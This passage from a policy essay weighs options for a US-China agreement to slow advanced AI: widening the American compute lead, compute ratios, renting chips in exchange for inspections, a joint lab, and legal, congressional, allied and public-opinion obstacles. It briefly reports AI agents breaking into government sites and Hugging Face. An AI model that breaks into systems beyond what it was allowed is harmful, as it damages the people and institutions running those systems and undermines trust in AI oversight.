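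This plan would take a long time. Even if Chinese progress stopped, the lead could grow by only one month each month, so it would take 10 months to reach a lead of 18 months and 16 months to reach 24. If China kept advancing at half the American pace, those times would double to 20 and 32 months. McGuire also says that AI's hacking ability is doubling every four months. If so, it would become 32 times as great in the 20 months before serious negotiations began.

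The increase would also be hard to achieve. IFP's figures imply that even if the United States ended all copying, it would need about three to ten times its current compute advantage.

McGuire's plan could also weaken both countries' incentives to negotiate. He wants China to feel seriously threatened, but a threatened country might turn to sabotage instead, and the United States would have less reason to bargain as its lead grew. He does not say how large that lead should be before the United States starts negotiating limits. If it promised to start talks at a stated lead or by a stated date, the plan would be more consistent, and China would have more reason to believe that the pressure was meant to lead to an agreement.

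Others might wait for a crisis. McGuire rejects waiting, but he thinks Chinese leaders lack the sense of shared danger that the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Americans and Russians. He says nuclear negotiations between the superpowers had produced nothing substantive before the crisis. He slightly overstates this, since the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 to ban nuclear explosions in Antarctica and let one another inspect their bases there. But limits on the superpowers' main testing programmes came only after the crisis.

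Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report, says that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. Washington and Beijing have responded to such incidents with a warning channel, but had still not settled its details when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A larger incident might persuade them to go further, but it might also make each blame the other, or be the very disaster an agreement was supposed to prevent.

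A crisis can create political will quickly, but nobody can design and test inspection equipment in a few weeks. Waiting for a crisis is therefore reasonable only for a government that builds the equipment beforehand.

American policy in late 2026 combines some of this advice. The government talks to China about accidents and tightens chip controls, but still licenses exports of the H200. This falls short of the maximum pressure McGuire advises. Trump and Bessent have not publicly described the pressure as preparation for an agreement to slow down.

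### What could make up for the lead

If the United States wants more than an equal share, the terms of a deal could provide it in several ways.

**A freeze that keeps the gap** would require the United States to give up the least, especially if it also froze the number of chips. China would face less risk and be assured of not falling further behind. That could appeal to Beijing if it expected the gap to grow, but not if it expected to catch up. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reports a speech Xi gave in July. A rule that kept China in second place would be easy to attack as one of those injustices.

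The two countries could keep building but agree on a ratio of compute, as the naval powers did with battleships. The ratio would have to be very unequal to preserve much of the US lead. On IFP's figures, a ratio of 4 to 1 would give the United States a lead of about six and a half months before any copying, half the lead from its present advantage of about 16 to 1. The naval ratio of 5 to 3 would give only about two and a half months. Many Japanese officers resented 5 to 3, and China would have to accept a much smaller share than Japan did for the United States to keep much of its lead.

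The United States could relax its export controls on chips if China let inspectors visit its data centres. McGuire would exclude this trade from the talks. He reports that Chinese companies and officials call the controls the biggest constraint on their AI, so his approach would leave out what China probably wants most. But the trade could have serious drawbacks, since extra Chinese compute would shorten the American lead and make cheating harder to deter.

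If the United States offered China access to chips in return for a deal, renting them would give it more leverage than selling them, because it can cut off access to a rented chip but cannot easily get back one it has sold. It could offer Chinese companies computing time in monitored data centres outside China and increase the amount after each successful round of inspections. Access would end if China blocked the inspectors. The November rules move in the opposite direction by restricting rented computing. China would also have to declare smuggled chips, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for them.

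**Shared benefits and trade.** The United States could give China access to finished AI products, such as new medicines or safety tools, while keeping its training methods to itself. China would then have less to gain from a race. In return, China could offer something unrelated to AI, such as a lasting promise to supply rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. That promise would be valuable to American industry. China has suspended its export controls on rare earths, but the suspension runs out on 10 January 2027, according to the German report on the Miami summit.

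Linking AI to trade could make an agreement possible, but also fragile. Either country could stop cooperating on AI because of a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, as China did with the nuclear talks in 2024.

Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one to form OpenSeek, named after OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would fund it generously enough to keep it ahead of every other laboratory. It would train one model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Both countries would then always have the best model in the world, so neither could fall behind.

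The proposal is for the two countries to share AI rather than give it up, because it has so many peaceful uses. Countries that give up missiles can spend the money on something else, but if they gave up advanced AI, they would lose cures and economic growth. AI models are also easy to share, because one country can use a copy while the other keeps using its own.

Chips are different because two countries cannot use the same one at the same time. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to divide the compute for running models roughly equally. If the American advantage in that compute is also 16 to 1, the United States would have to give up about 47% of what it has. That is a very large concession, since compute is the country's most secure advantage, and Goldstein and Salib do not explain what would persuade it to agree.

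The joint laboratory would also have to stay ahead of secret national projects, which could use everything their countries' researchers learned there. If one of these projects overtook it, the other country might not know, so the two countries would still need a way to find hidden data centres. A smaller laboratory, limited to research on how AI systems fail, would reveal less and could start sooner, though it would not stop the race.

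### Obstacles at home

American AI companies would probably go to court if the government made them publish their methods. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them. But it held that a company has no such claim if it submits information in return for a licence, knowing that the government may disclose it. Congress would therefore face less legal risk if it made openness a condition of permission for future training runs than if it ordered companies to publish secrets they already hold.

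The leading country may be able to share some information without losing much of its lead. IFP researchers writing in Noahpinion think that most leading companies in both countries already understand the general technical trends in AI, so publishing them would not change the balance between the two countries. The researchers would be more cautious about sharing recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, and they would not legally require companies to publish general research.

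**Congress.** A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. In 1999, the treaty banning all nuclear tests got 48 votes, 19 fewer than it needed. A president could instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by simple majorities, as Nixon did with the 1972 limits on missile launchers. Under a 1961 law, a president who wants to limit American armaments needs a treaty or the approval of Congress, though lawyers would probably argue over whether data centres count as armaments.

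A president might try to make a deal without the Senate's consent, but a successor could easily withdraw from it. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran this way, and Donald Trump left it three years later. China would have good reason to doubt an American promise that rested on one president's signature, particularly if China had to open its data centres first.

**Allies.** Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, so the United States does not control the supply by itself. An agreement that counted chips would need records from Taiwan and ASML, and any limit on chips would cost them sales. CSIS reports that Beijing wants Washington to put pressure on Taiwan, so Taiwanese leaders might worry even more that the United States would make concessions on Taiwan to get an AI agreement.

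**Public opinion.** In spring 2025, researchers asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% gave it 10 out of 10, and 72% gave it at least 6. Concern about a Chinese lead was rated almost the same. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND concludes that many of them care about the opportunities in AI, while worries about China reflect broader views of the country.

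A politician who proposed to give up the lead would therefore start at a disadvantage. Some still propose drastic limits on AI. In November, VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, had called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither of the two questions that RAND reports was about whether people would trade part of the lead for a lower risk of disaster, and people answered them more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.
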